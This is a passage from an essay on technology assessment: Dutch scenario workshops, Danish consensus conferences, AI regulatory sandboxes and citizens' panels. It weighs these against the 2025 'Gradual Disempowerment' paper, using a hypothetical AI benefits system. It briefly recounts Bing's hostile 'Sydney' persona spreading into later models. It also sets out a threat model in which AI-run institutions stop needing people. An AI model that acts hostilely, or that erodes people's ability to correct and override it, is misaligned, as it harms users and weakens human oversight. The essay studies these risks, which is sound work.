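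Firms were waiting for regulators to clarify the rules before they invested in these products, and regulators were waiting for firms to bring the products out. Haico te Kulve and Arie Rip thought the workshop needed people from every part of this "waiting game": material suppliers, food brands, research institutes, regulators and campaign groups. They particularly wanted retailers, because a supermarket chain can keep a product off its shelves.

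They wrote three scenarios for the participants to discuss.

- In "Little Nano", nobody tries to end the waiting. Research institutes turn to work that pays off sooner, the big promises fade, and firms seem content.
- In "Regulation Helps", politicians and campaigners press the food authorities to assess the risks and regulate them. Retailers and shoppers gain confidence, and large firms cautiously develop products. Small firms struggle with the cost of complying.
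- In "Thresholds are passed", researchers and industrialists persuade some critical campaign groups to join them in a shared forum. The groups hope to influence the technology, and the firms hope that the groups' presence will make the products more acceptable. Government agencies and drug companies join later.

The scenarios, which participants could change, were meant to help people see how their choices depended on one another. But nanotechnology advances further in each scenario than in the one before, and it advances furthest when critics cooperate. None of the scenarios has critics join the forum and persuade everyone else to give up on a product. Campaigners who wanted a moratorium on nanoparticles until the particles were shown to be safe had no reason to want the waiting to end. The workshop's organisers recognise part of this problem, saying that promoters will see such a workshop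 as a way to break the deadlock and that organisers have to negotiate its content with their sponsors.

Te Kulve and Rip say little about what participants did afterwards, only that evaluations of similar workshops found some broader thinking and some use of new insights. A doctoral thesis from the same programme, van Merkerk's *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (2007), gives much more detail. It evaluated four workshops on lab-on-a-chip technology, which uses tiny channels of fluid to do laboratory tests on a small device. Participants first worked out their own scenarios in interviews, then attended an afternoon workshop, either with others from the field or in a mixed group that included outsiders such as healthcare professionals.

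In one mixed workshop, the participants voted on which of ten issues to discuss. The question of what the real market would be in 2010 got the most votes, with eight, while the privacy of genetic information got none. Including a wider range of people evidently does not ensure that they discuss the issues that might worry the public.

When van Merkerk interviewed the participants two months later, 85% had changed their scenarios, at least in details. Three-quarters said they now took more people or issues into account in their work, and about half had become more open to different kinds of partners. On the day, 98% had expressed interest in follow-up activities, but hardly anyone had done anything new since, apart from a few who had arranged to meet again or had developed an idea within their own organisation. One scientist had been "full of plans" on the train home but had not carried them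 out. Some participants said they could act only when new projects started, so two months may have been too soon to see changes in what they did.

This is reasonable evidence that the participants learned something, but very weak evidence that the workshops affected the technology. The results depend mostly on what participants reported about themselves to van Merkerk, who had run the project. He compared the workshops with one another, but not with a group of similar people who had attended none. More than a year later, one professor told him that a company spun off from the professor's research group was working with a health insurer, but van Merkerk does not count this as a direct effect. Some participants in such workshops may already have had broad views. In te Kulve's 2011 thesis, *Anticipatory Interventions and the Co-Evolution of Nanotechnology and Society*, the people studied considered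 wider social issues than their positions in the industry would suggest.

### When the important decisions come later

Even a workshop that changed what researchers did might not change what reached people's homes. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* makes this objection by following titanium dioxide particles through the economy. A chemical company sells them to makers of self-cleaning tiles and glass, who sell to builders. Households then live in the buildings and may drill into the tiles or tear them out. At each stage, people make decisions that the original developers cannot control. The uses can also change. One London researcher studying materials for solar cells found that the work could also lead to chemical sensors for airport security and to electronic displays.

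The paper recommends keeping early engagement and continuing to shape the technology downstream, closer to the people who use it. For example, a government might buy solar-powered street lights, or change building rules and taxes to favour renewable energy. It could then steer towards a general goal, such as cleaner energy, without having to predict which material would achieve it. The paper also acknowledges that developers of something with a narrow purpose, such as chips for analysing cells, may be easier to steer. The lab-on-a-chip workshops were therefore a fairly favourable test of early engagement, but they still produced little action.

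General-purpose AI is much closer to the case of titanium dioxide. The developer of a language model cannot know that a benefits office will one day use it to assess claims, and people meeting at the developer's headquarters would probably never discuss caseworkers. The office makes the important choices when it writes the contract and decides how many staff to keep. Claimants and caseworkers would need to be involved at that stage, even if someone had consulted the public when the model was new.

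Public engagement can also come too late or fail to influence decisions. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that it remains marginal because organisations make their main commitments elsewhere, often before inviting the public. The Dutch government began a national dialogue on nanotechnology in 2009, but Krabbenborg found in *A democratic inquiry launched and lost* that the issues people raised never became connected to decisions in research and policy institutions.

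### Regulatory sandboxes

The closest current equivalent in AI is supervised testing in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. According to the law firm CMS, developers can also build and train systems in a sandbox and, where appropriate, test them in real-world conditions. Like strategic niche management, sandboxes give developers a protected place to experiment.

In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox, according to a count by the European Parliament's research service cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Five other countries were setting one up, four said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 systems in the Act's high-risk category.

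The Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. On 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments, now in force, that moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The amendments also allow the European Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox, according to a European Parliament summary.

A sandbox has a narrower purpose than a Dutch workshop. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes the aims as greater legal certainty, easier compliance and the sharing of good practice. It also cites a World Bank warning, based on financial technology, that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. The main participants are the developer and the regulator. Testing a claims system in a sandbox might reveal that it wrongly refused people with rare illnesses,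 and the developer could then correct it before any office bought it. A scenario workshop would be unlikely to reveal such an error. But the developer and the regulator would have no particular reason to ask whether an office should replace its caseworkers with the system.

Sandboxes are therefore better suited to first-order learning. They let people correct a faulty system early, but do little for people who object to a system that works as intended.

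### Why developers take part

Constructive assessment relies on developers having a reason to listen. Food companies interested in nanotechnology had seen the public reject genetically modified food, and they knew that retailers could refuse to stock their products. They could also take time to talk without falling behind, because their competitors were waiting too. Firms competed less to sell nanotechnology than states did to fund it.

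The risk of rejection does not lead every firm to talk to civil society groups. Te Kulve and Rip contrast two chemical companies. Monsanto refused to discuss its genetically modified products with such groups, while DuPont worked with the campaign group Environmental Defense on a framework for the risks of nanomaterials.

Collingridge's worry about competition also applies to constructive technology assessment, because firms racing to release a product have more to lose from the delay that consultation causes. Three meetings and a redesign might take a year, and a firm that expects a rival to release a similar product next month may decide to fix the problems later. Firms in a race will probably still hold quick consultations that do not affect the release date.

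A firm racing its competitors still needs some people's acceptance, perhaps more than before. If several suppliers offer similar systems, a scandal can send customers to a competitor within weeks. But the firm mainly needs the acceptance of people who can hold it back, such as customers, investors and any regulator able to block a sale. Disability claimants cannot take their claims to another government the way shoppers who dislike a food package can buy another brand. The supplier's customer is the ministry, so the supplier needs to care what claimants think only if the ministry does. Caseworkers have some influence while the office needs them to run the service or help install the new system, but they lose much of it once they are replaced.

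Constructive technology assessment depends on people having leverage over developers and does little to give it to them. An AI company might invite claimants to a workshop out of goodwill and learn a great deal from them, but the claimants could not make the company act on what they said. Anyone who proposes such workshops as a remedy for gradual disempowerment needs to explain why developers would still have to listen once they no longer needed the participants' business, work or consent.

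Technology forcing is less vulnerable to this problem because it does not rely on developers wanting anyone's approval. If a law required every claims system to give reasons that a claimant could challenge, all suppliers would face the same requirement, so complying would not put any of them at a competitive disadvantage. Claimants would still need a government willing to pass and enforce the law, even if ministers worried about falling behind other countries.

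## Danish consensus conferences and citizens' panels on AI

Danish technology assessors asked ordinary citizens to do the assessing, and they wanted to influence Parliament rather than the people who design technologies, whom Dutch assessors tried to influence. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Parliament, developed the consensus conference, in which about fourteen citizens question experts on a technology and then write recommendations. It held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011 (Gakhal and Chen, 2020, *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods*).

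### How a consensus conference worked

The Board adapted the format from medicine, where panels of mostly professionals heard evidence about a treatment and agreed on a judgement. The Board used panels of lay people instead. In *The Consensus Conference*, Klüver (2025) believes this was the first method that let citizens advise a parliament directly.

According to the Board's own description, preserved in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, the organisers wrote to about 1,000 randomly chosen adults and picked 14 of those who wanted to take part. They mixed ages, sexes, occupations, education levels and regions as far as they could. Fourteen people cannot represent a nation statistically, and Klüver says the Board wanted diversity rather than representativeness.

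The panel prepared over two weekends. Its members read about the subject, got to know one another, wrote the questions for the conference, and helped choose the experts who would answer them.

The conference took three days, and the public could attend. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts answered the panel's questions. On the second morning, the panel asked individual experts to explain or expand on their answers, and the audience could ask questions too. The panel spent the rest of the day writing a document, often until late in the evening, looking for wording that all its members could accept. On the third day, it presented the document to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual mistakes but had no say over the panel's opinions. The Board then sent the document and the experts' papers to members of Parliament.

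The subjects included gene therapy, electronic identity cards, fishing and, in 1993, the future of the private car. The Board looked for topical issues on which people needed expert help and had not yet made up their minds.

This procedure gave citizens some power over experts, whom Collingridge thought too sure of themselves. Blok (2007) studied a conference held in May 2003 on the use of economics in environmental policy. The panel made the economists defend values and methods they normally took for granted. The economists did not defend them very well, and Blok suggests this was because they had never thought much about their own values.

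### Food irradiation in 1989

From 22 to 24 May 1989, a panel met in Christiansborg, the palace that houses the Danish Parliament, to discuss food irradiation. Food is irradiated to kill microbes and insects and to make it keep longer. Parliament's research committee had organised the conference with the Board, so some of the politicians who would receive the panel's verdict had helped request it.

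International opinion of food irradiation was favourable at the time. The IAEA (1989), the United Nations' nuclear agency, had just reported on an international conference whose final document said that irradiation could reduce food poisoning and prevent losses after harvest. Some governments accepted the document only with reservations.

Accounts of the Board's work usually report that the Danish Parliament followed the panel and decided against food irradiation in general, with an exception for dried spices. It is hard to tell how much the panel contributed, because politicians might have been wary of irradiated food anyway, three years after Chernobyl. When the Board wanted an example of its influence, it instead chose a ban on using genetic tests in hiring and insurance.

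The caution may have been unnecessary. The European Environment Agency later examined 88 alleged cases of governments regulating something that proved harmless and found only four clear examples, one of which was food irradiation. The agency was judging regulation in general, not the Danish decision. But even if Denmark was wrong, the mistake would have led to some food poisoning and spoiled food. It would also have been easy to undo, since Parliament could change the rule at any time and no industry would have grown up around the absence of irradiation. Collingridge would have considered this a much more forgivable mistake than building an unnecessary nuclear power station.

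### Influence on Parliament

The irradiation and genetic testing cases are the best remembered, but they are probably not typical. In 1999 a panel of 14 on genetically modified food rejected a complete ban but wanted very strict rules, including some to prevent monopolies. It also wanted more public research, so that the authorities would know as much about the technology as the manufacturers did. Gakhal and Chen do not report whether any of this became policy.

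*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is the main study of the conferences' influence. Joss surveyed members of the Danish Parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length and polled the public to find out how many people had heard of the conferences. He concluded that public participation can help elected representatives to assess technology but cannot replace their assessment. He also thought public participation was more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate.

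A panel of fourteen breaks up after the third day and has no office, staff or money with which to complain if Parliament ignores it. Unions, consumer groups and newspapers can quote the panel's verdict for years, and politicians have other reasons to keep on good terms with these groups. Much of a panel's influence may therefore come from organisations that existed before it met.

### How the Board lost its funding

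Denmark set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 and made it an independent body in 1995. The 1995 act required it to favour methods that directly involved the public and to report every year to Parliament, which had no duty to reply.

On 15 November 2011 all the Danish parties in Parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a reserve for research, which brought it to 986 million. They would find part of the money by ending the Board's grant. According to the bill that followed, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the grant for 2011 was 10.5 million kroner, or about 1% of the enlarged reserve. (Folketinget is the Danish Parliament.)

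Three days after the agreement, EPTA (2011), the network of European bodies that assess technology for parliaments, protested in an open letter that described the Board as a leader in the field. The parliamentary committee's report on the bill, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), also praised the Board's independence, impartiality and fresh thinking, but recommended that Parliament abolish it. The committee was pleased that a private foundation would carry on the work, and looked forward to cooperating with the foundation as long as this did not commit Parliament to any particular spending.

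Opponents of the American Office of Technology Assessment had called it wasteful, but neither the Danish bill nor the committee's report criticized the Board. The parties preferred to spend the money on research, and no group of voters was angry enough to stop them.

The foundation has done fairly well since. It opened in June 2012 and, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, is funded by commercial income, which it spends on public purposes. It takes on projects for paying clients, under rules meant to limit the clients' influence. In 2023 it merged with another Danish organisation that works on public participation. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* gives an expected combined staff of 65. The foundation took the name Democracy X in 2024.

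Danish citizens can therefore still take part in assessing technology, but someone must be willing to fund each project. TrygFonden, a private foundation, started a Danish public hearing on AI and published the results in *Afrapportering på folkehøring* (2024). Relations with Parliament have also become more distant. In 1989 a parliamentary committee helped organise the irradiation conference, whereas in July 2025 Democracy X (2025) had to write to Parliament's education committee to request a meeting about generative AI.

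### Two citizens' panels on AI

Other countries have since used similar methods for AI. Belgium held a panel in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty randomly selected Belgians met over three weekends between February and April and agreed on nine key messages about AI in Europe. The first message listed in Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) is that AI must assist people at work and not replace them. The panel also wanted an ambitious strategy for introducing AI, with more investment. Missions Publiques, one of the organisers, describes the messages in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* as a general direction rather than specific measures.

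The panel presented its report on 25 May. In its press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the Belgian Presidency acknowledged that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the content of the AI Act. It was too late to close that distance in the act itself, because the Council had given its final approval on 21 May. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, hoped that the panel's messages would inspire the next European Commission's plans for 2024 to 2029, and said that the Belgian government could use them in deciding its own positions. AGE Platform Europe, which campaigns for older people, quotes a general response from Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the Commission, that did not commit the Commission to anything. She said that AI had great potential, that nobody should be left behind and that people needed transparent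 places to discuss it.

The second panel met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers describe it in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 names from this group, weighting the draw so that the panel would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

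The participants spent the first day learning about AI, and later chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They summarized their view as "AI, good servant, bad master." They wanted a federal AI office, long-term funding for research, help for people who have to change careers, and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted limits on AI systems that make decisions by themselves, and for everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI.

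EPFL held the assembly on its own initiative, so no minister or parliament had asked for the proposals. The participants presented them "in the hope that they will be well received".

The choice the lay panel asked for would affect institutions as well as the people choosing. If disability claimants could refuse to let an AI system assess them, the benefits office would have to keep employing caseworkers who could do it. The office could then return to its old methods fairly quickly if the system went wrong, which is what Collingridge wanted. The caseworkers would also keep some influence over the office, even if the system never made a mistake. Without any theory of disempowerment, the panel had proposed a measure that serves both purposes, though it had no power to enact it.

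### Who is missing, and who decides

Critics of such panels have three main complaints. The first is that they are "invited", meaning that an organisation chooses the subject, the timing and the participants. Genus and Stirling cite research suggesting that invited participation can reinforce choices that politicians have already made, when it ought to question them. *Towards Innovation Democracy* (Stirling, 2014), a paper based on a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, explains why the choice of question matters. Debates about innovation tend to be about whether to go ahead, how fast, and who is winning. Stirling would rather people asked which way to go, what the alternatives are, who says so and why. If these questions never come up, powerful interests benefit, because the direction they favour looks like the only one.

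The Danish method partly avoids this problem. The Board chose the subject, but the panel wrote the questions, helped pick the witnesses and drafted the conclusions. Klüver, whose foundation succeeded the Board, emphasises this control. Citizens also do not always stay within the limits an organiser sets. A university centre that promotes AI research invited the Swiss participants, who told it they did not want an "all-AI" world.

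The next complaint is about the absence of what the political theorist Langdon Winner called "missing actors", people who have no part in decisions about a technology but will have to live with the results. Random selection helps, but people also have to accept the invitation. Only about 2.5% of those whom EPFL contacted offered to attend for four days. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little. Very few of the final 40 were unemployed, and most came from households with enough money. Someone too ill to work, whose benefits an AI system might soon decide, was unlikely to attend. An organiser who wanted to hear from benefit claimants would have to recruit them directly.

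The most serious complaint is that panels have no power over the decision. The Belgian panel is a clear example. It discussed AI in Europe while the EU was completing its main AI law, and reported when the law was finished.

One reply is that panels should not have such power. Nobody elected the fourteen Danes who discussed irradiation, and it would be strange if they could overrule a parliament elected by millions. This reply fits Joss's view of participation as an aid to representatives. It is a good answer to anyone who wants panels to make laws, but it doesn't excuse a government that asks for advice and then rejects it without saying why.

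Other replies would connect panels more closely to decisions, as Ireland has done with referendums. A citizens' assembly there recommended more liberal abortion law in 2017, and voters changed the constitution a year later. The Irish parliament's committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025 and, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeated the call in June 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent, properly resourced assembly for the United Kingdom. A permanent body could at least notice when ministers ignored its advice and ask them about it the following year. However, the Danish Board was also permanent until Parliament cut it to save money.

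Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, look to AI companies as well as governments. They argue that democratic processes would be especially valuable for decisions that affect a whole society, and propose a framework of "democracy levels". They call Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI promising first steps. In the latter, members of the public helped write principles for a model. Such exercises can cover decisions that no parliament is considering, but a company that sets one up voluntarily can usually end it just as easily, without needing political parties to agree.

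### The dilemma of societal alignment

Researchers on responsible innovation had already tried to describe this lack of power as a problem in its own right. *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment* (Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion to the Collingridge dilemma. The problem is how to keep the aims of science and innovation in line with the needs and values of many groups, who disagree with one another and have unequal power. People could face this problem even if they could predict every effect of a technology.

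Their best example is the smart grid, an electricity network that uses digital controls to match demand to supply. Engineers who test one may treat households mainly as "barriers" to the technology. If electricity costs more at certain hours, people who can run the washing machine at night or afford an electric car save money, while people who can do neither may pay more. The grid still works as its designers intended, and its advocates may describe it as empowering consumers.

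Ribeiro and colleagues admit that they use "dilemma" loosely, to mean a difficult problem rather than a choice between two bad options. They recommend that institutions state clearly what right people have to take part in decisions, and that organisations accept goals and procedures worked out with others. They acknowledge that many innovators would find this hard to accept.

They are less fair to Collingridge. They associate his dilemma with central control by formal institutions, and complain that he never says who "we" are when he asks whether we can get technology to do what we want. The complaint is reasonable, but their description fits his dilemma better than his remedies. He wanted each group to have a veto, which is more power than most citizens' panels have ever had.

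In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. Ribeiro and colleagues used the word for the relation between innovation and society seven years before the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. The claim that AI has to be aligned with society as well as with its users therefore repeats an older idea. But the older paper treats unequal power as a long-standing fault that better procedures could reduce, and does not consider that institutions might come to depend less on people over time.

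### Why a government would listen

Better procedures depend on someone with power agreeing to use them. In 1989 Danish politicians had practical reasons to care what a lay panel thought of irradiated food. Shoppers could have refused to buy it, wasting food companies' investment, and voters could have punished a government that seemed careless about what they ate. The panel gave Parliament an early and fairly cheap indication of what the public would accept.

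A government that wants to automate its benefits office has less need of such a warning, because claimants and former caseworkers have little power over it. Both groups can vote, but they are a small part of the electorate, and the Danish parties evidently did not expect to lose many votes by closing the Board. If governments also came to depend less on people's work and taxes, as the 2025 paper warns, they would have even less reason to consult anyone. Some researchers hope AI systems could run discussions among millions of people, but ministers would still have to want the results.

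The people who most need protection therefore get the least from voluntary consultation. Claimants would be safer if a panel's proposal became a legal right while the government still had reasons to grant it. A claimant with a right to a human caseworker could go to court if the office refused, instead of waiting for the minister to take an interest.

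## The remedies proposed in the 2025 "Gradual Disempowerment" paper

Governments consult people partly because they need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues ask what would happen if governments no longer needed people, and conclude that people might never regain their lost influence. They presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

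### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that elections do less to make a government responsive than less visible pressures, which come from its dependence on its people. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and it needs most people to obey the law without constant force. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence was a key reason why states became more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

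The paper's best evidence for what happens when a government doesn't depend on its citizens comes from rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could put other countries in a similar position. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from their output, and the government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or productive.

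The comparison is suggestive, but oil does not always have this effect. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Rights may therefore outlast a government's dependence on its citizens, even if that dependence helped citizens win them. Norway is not a full test, though, because its government still needs Norwegian teachers, nurses and soldiers.

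Kulveit and colleagues expect wages to shrink towards zero as a share of output, while more and more spending goes to AI operations such as building computing infrastructure. The economy might still grow quickly. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses can use those resources more profitably.

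The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do, since a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to fail and the idea died with it. AI systems can produce and select ideas and pass them to other AI systems. The paper's example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney is weak evidence that culture could continue without people.

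Governments have their own reasons to automate. They fear falling behind other countries, and replacing officials with software saves money and removes people who might take bribes or build up a following.

### How the pressures reinforce one another

The parts of a society can keep one another in check, as when voters control the state or the state regulates companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence also travels in the other direction, and that nothing about these connections favours people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

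Fixing one part can also weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their work to AI, they depend more on the state while it depends less on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what voters see and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state exposes it to whatever influence AI has on their opinions.

This part of the argument is hard to test, because a determined pessimist could describe almost any remedy as moving the problem somewhere else. But it suggests a practical way to check a remedy by asking who could later withdraw it and whether they would have any reason not to.

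### Measuring, limiting, strengthening and aligning

Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four groups.

- **Measuring disempowerment.** Researchers would track how much influence people still have over companies, culture and governments.
- **Limiting AI's influence.** Governments would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax the revenue they generate. Social norms would discourage AI that is too autonomous or answers to nobody.
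- **Strengthening human influence.** Democratic processes would become faster and more representative, and AI systems would have to produce work that people can understand. People might also have AI delegates to speak for them, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining.
- **Aligning whole systems.** Researchers would work out how an economy or a state made up of both people and AI could go on serving people.

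Technology assessors would recognise many of these remedies. Limits and taxes are ordinary regulation, and the Danish Board of Technology spent decades trying to make democratic decisions about technology more representative. Aligning whole systems is the least familiar proposal, and it is a research programme rather than a policy a government could adopt. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence.

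"Gradual Disempowerment" also acknowledges that limits are weak, because they usually mean giving up something valuable. The more valuable it is, the more companies gain by evading the limit. Countries face the same temptation. If some forgo the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps" unless countries coordinate.

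The same difficulty affects some of the measures meant to strengthen human influence. Consulting citizens slows a parliament down, and a company required to use explainable AI systems may lose business to competitors without that requirement. AI delegates are partly meant to avoid this disadvantage by helping people keep up.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how long stopgaps might delay disempowerment. Sahoo argues that governments keep moving money and experts to the most visible crisis and gradually lose the specialists who could have challenged an AI system's decisions, until rebuilding that expertise costs more than anyone is willing to pay. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach the point of no return after 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and after 25 to 35 years with measures such as formal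 ways to contest decisions.

These figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose, not on observations of real institutions, so they are unsuitable as a forecast. But the simulation illustrates how a measure can slow a decline without stopping it. Sahoo wants governments to accept some intentional inefficiency instead, including protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate on important decisions themselves. Collingridge would have valued the extra decade more than Sahoo does, as long as people used it to learn.

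### How long people wait for a reversal

The benefits office example illustrates the effect of human leverage. Suppose the office has replaced all its caseworkers with an AI system, and everyone now knows that the system wrongly refuses many claims. Let *h* be the chance in any year that the people harmed win a reversal. If *h* stays the same, they will wait 1/*h* years on average. The average wait *W* consists of one year plus, with probability 1 − *h*, another wait of the same average length, so *W* = 1 + (1 − *h*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*h*.

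As before, the system does £30 million of harm a year, and rehiring and training staff costs £60 million.

| | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 2 years | 20 years |
| Harm during the wait | £60m | £600m |
| Cost of reversal | £60m | £60m |
| Total | £120m | £660m |

The table leaves out any harm done before people discover the error and while the office is rehiring. Halving the cost of reversal would save £30 million in either column. Raising *h* from 0.05 to 0.1 would save £300 million.

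Technology assessment mainly lowers the cost of reversing a mistake, for example by advising the office to automate in phases. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about *h*, the yearly chance that the mistake is reversed. Under the phased plan, a mistake does £18 million of harm a year and costs only £3 million to reverse, but with *h* at 0.05 the average total is still £363 million. Flexibility therefore loses most of its benefit if nobody can make the office reverse the mistake.

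The office also has a financial reason to let people wait. Replacing all its caseworkers saves it £20 million a year, or £400 million over 20 years, while the harm falls on claimants. A minister who looks only at the office's budget would see the mistake as a success. The caseworkers could once have gone on strike in support of the claimants, but they no longer work there.

Lowering the cost of reversal probably also raises *h*, because a minister will agree to spend £3 million more readily than £60 million. Collingridge's proposal to give each affected group a veto would raise *h* far more. Technology assessors have therefore addressed *h*, but they have said much less about how weak groups could raise it than about how to keep the cost of reversal low.

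The claimants risk never winning only if *h*, their chance of winning in a given year, keeps falling fast enough. Even if *h* stayed at 0.05 forever, they would almost certainly win eventually. But suppose *h* starts at 0.5 and halves every year as the claimants and their allies lose influence. The chance that they never win is then 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 and so on, or about 29%.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in words. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible reasons why people's influence would decline, but they do not show that it would decline fast enough to meet this demanding standard.

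There are no good statistics on *h* for existing technologies. An economist with long experience as a regulator gave a rough comparison in April 2025, at a meeting about the paper at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. According to the anonymised record, *xRisk and gradual disempowerment*, it took about 20 years before anybody seriously tried to regulate digital platforms, and by then the damage was "adding up and multiplying". Part of that time was spent discovering the harm, so the delay is not an estimate of *h*. It does show that a 20-year wait is realistic even when governments still need their citizens.

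### Winner and reverse adaptation

Collingridge's late stage already includes slow correction of this kind, because groups that have adapted to a technology will defend it. A supplier that lobbies ministers to keep its claims system lowers *h*, and Collingridge would have called this entrenchment.

Three years before Collingridge's book, Winner (1977) had gone further in *Autonomous Technology*. He argued that large technical systems often reverse the order people like to think they follow, in which they choose a goal, find a suitable tool and then judge the result by the original goal. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

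One of his examples is the multiple-choice test in American schools. Computers could score only what pupils marked in pencil on an answer sheet, so schools concentrated on the skills the tests measured. According to an official of the testing organisation, teachers said that schools would not value writing unless the College Board, which ran the tests, required it. Similarly, a benefits office that judges itself by how many claims it processes each day may start out aiming to support disabled people and end up aiming to decide quickly.

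Winner thought that whole organisations could do this to the society around them, and he described five ways:

- They control their markets, for instance by buying up suppliers.
- They influence the politicians and agencies that are supposed to regulate them.
- They look for a new mission when the old one is finished, as NASA did after the Moon landings.
- They create the needs that they go on to satisfy.
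- They find or exaggerate a crisis that only they can solve.

American power companies combined the last two in the 1970s by advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. Collingridge's hedging circle is a similar but less cynical process, in which planners build power stations and so create the demand they forecast.

The idea that institutions drift away from human purposes was therefore nearly fifty years old when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. Winner's list even includes their claim that companies can influence the governments meant to control them. But Winner stressed that his systems had people inside them, "fully present, acting, and thinking". The power companies advertised because they needed customers, and schools that changed what they taught still needed teachers and pupils. Reverse adaptation is a way of getting people to cooperate, while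 Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that could stop needing that cooperation.

The diagnosis in "Gradual Disempowerment" is different, but it applies only to the extent that AI can replace people. Until AI can do that, Winner and Collingridge explain most of what is going wrong. An office that ignores complaints because its managers like their new statistics is an example of reverse adaptation, whether or not it uses AI.

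The 2025 paper does not mention Collingridge, Winner or work on technology assessment, although its related-work section covers philosophy, economics, history, sociology and AI research. The closest work it cites is Allan Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. Kulveit and colleagues take from it the argument that economic and military competition restricts what societies can choose.

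Kulveit and colleagues could have drawn on the older work, since Brundage's 2019 doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University had already connected AI governance to the literature on responsible innovation. They themselves call for help from other disciplines and for historical studies of earlier technological transitions.

People have reinvented older remedies. At the Nesta meeting, one speaker recommended using AI to help workers with tasks they do badly, such as predicting which hospital patients are in immediate danger, instead of replacing them in tasks they do well. Croy had given much the same advice about teachers in 1996.

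### Small steps

The two traditions seem to contradict each other about small steps. Collingridge wanted people to avoid any decision they could not take in small steps, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that human influence could be lost through "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", each of them sensible for whoever makes it.

Suppose a benefits office employs 1,000 caseworkers and replaces 100 of them with an AI system every year. Each year it reviews the results and finds that decisions have become faster and more accurate. Rehiring the last 100 would be cheap, so each step looks easy to correct. After nine years, 100 caseworkers are left. A strike, which would once have stopped payments across the country, might now cause only a few delays. No single step took away the caseworkers' power, and the office didn't notice the loss because it was reviewing the AI system for mistakes.

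*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general pattern, in which people reasonably hand decisions over to AI, but these transfers together weaken the institutions through which people could challenge them.

An incrementalist could fairly reply that Collingridge recommended small steps only together with a veto for each group affected. An office that replaces its staff a hundred at a time without asking them is therefore not practising incrementalism, even though its steps are small. If caseworkers and claimants had a veto, they could stop the replacements when they felt their position weakening.

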